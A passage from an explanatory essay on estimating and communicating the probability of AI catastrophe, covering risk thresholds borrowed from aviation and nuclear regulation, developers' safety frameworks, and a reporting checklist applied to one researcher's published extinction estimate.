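Broad bands suit rough estimates because many disagreements don't move a risk from one band to another, but this one would. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, a total risk of 0.1% to 20% becomes 0.007% to 1.5% over five years, which covers the bottom three bands. In practice, officials don't have to choose between these bands, because the register classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and they assess chronic risks by a separate method. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that another department's AI risk register includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

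Other industries set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. For nuclear plants, the British regulator calls a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The comparison with AI is loose because the nuclear limits apply to a single plant, but an extinction risk of 20% by 2100 is about 0.3% a year, 30 times the unacceptable level. Even the sceptics' 0.1% is about 1 in 74,000 a year, well above the broadly acceptable level.

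Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for companies to apply such limits directly. They recommend that companies set a risk threshold, use it to work out which AI capabilities would be too dangerous, and then base decisions mostly on tests for those capabilities. Suppose the limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack made possible by AI, and ten groups a year attempt one. If a certain model skill would give each group a 1-in-50,000 chance of success, the total risk is about 1 in 5,000 per year, twice the limit. That skill becomes the capability threshold, and before releasing a model that has it, the company needs safeguards that would stop at least half of the attempts.

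A risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Because of that incentive, and because somebody has to weigh harms against benefits, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and consider regulators the most legitimate people to set them.

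Most current rules for AI don't specify what probability of harm is too high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. Many also judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, but their baselines differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance, because its framework ruled out "severe harm" without defining it. Anthropic's August 2026 safety report called the risk of catastrophe from AI doing research on its own "low", but with less confidence than before, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to take account of the severity and probability of risks, but the passage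 that Koessler and colleagues quote doesn't specify what probability is too high.

### A reporting checklist

A probability of catastrophe is much more useful if whoever publishes it also reports nine other things. The table applies them to a well-known estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. On 9 September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest, Hubinger posted that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

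| What to report | Hubinger's estimate |
|---|---|
| Exact event | AI kills all humans. The post doesn't say whether this includes people using AI as a weapon, or a collapse with a few survivors. |
| Date | Within a decade, so by September 2036 |
| Who was asked | One specialist, who volunteered the number |
| Question format | A percentage in a social media post, with no comparison risks |
| Pooling rule | None. "We" covers the belief that AI could kill everyone, but the number is Hubinger's own. |
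| Spread | Only a lower limit, which fits both 11% and 90% |
| Conditions | None stated, so the number should already allow for any new laws or safety research |
| Record on related questions | None mentioned |
| Values, stated separately | None. The post doesn't say what the risk would justify. |

Some of these details changed as the estimate spread. Maxwell's headline has "10%" instead of "more than 10%", and the article's opening adds a condition that isn't in the post, "without proper safeguards". CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), leaves out the deadline.

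In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) objects that the public takes a figure like this for an expert measurement, when it isn't based on any data or model. Gold wants AI researchers to warn people without numbers, and writes that "of course AI poses serious risks". But a reader can't tell from those words whether Gold means 0.1% or 20%. Hubinger would do better to keep the number, call it a personal guess, and add a range and the main reasons.

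The estimate is also high compared with those of other specialists. The median specialist on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 5% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. Hubinger's figure is at least twice that, even though it is for a far worse event and an earlier date.

The weight someone gives Hubinger's estimate can still decide what they do. Carl, from the previous section, puts the risk at 0.5% and rejects the precaution because that is below his break-even probability of 1.25%. If he moves towards Hubinger's 10% using the earlier rule for combining two estimates, b + w(c − b), he changes his mind once the weight w is above about 8%. That is a small weight, but if Carl gave it to every alarming number he read, anybody could change his decision by announcing one. He should give Hubinger's estimate that much weight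 only if he can find out the reasons for it and they are sound.
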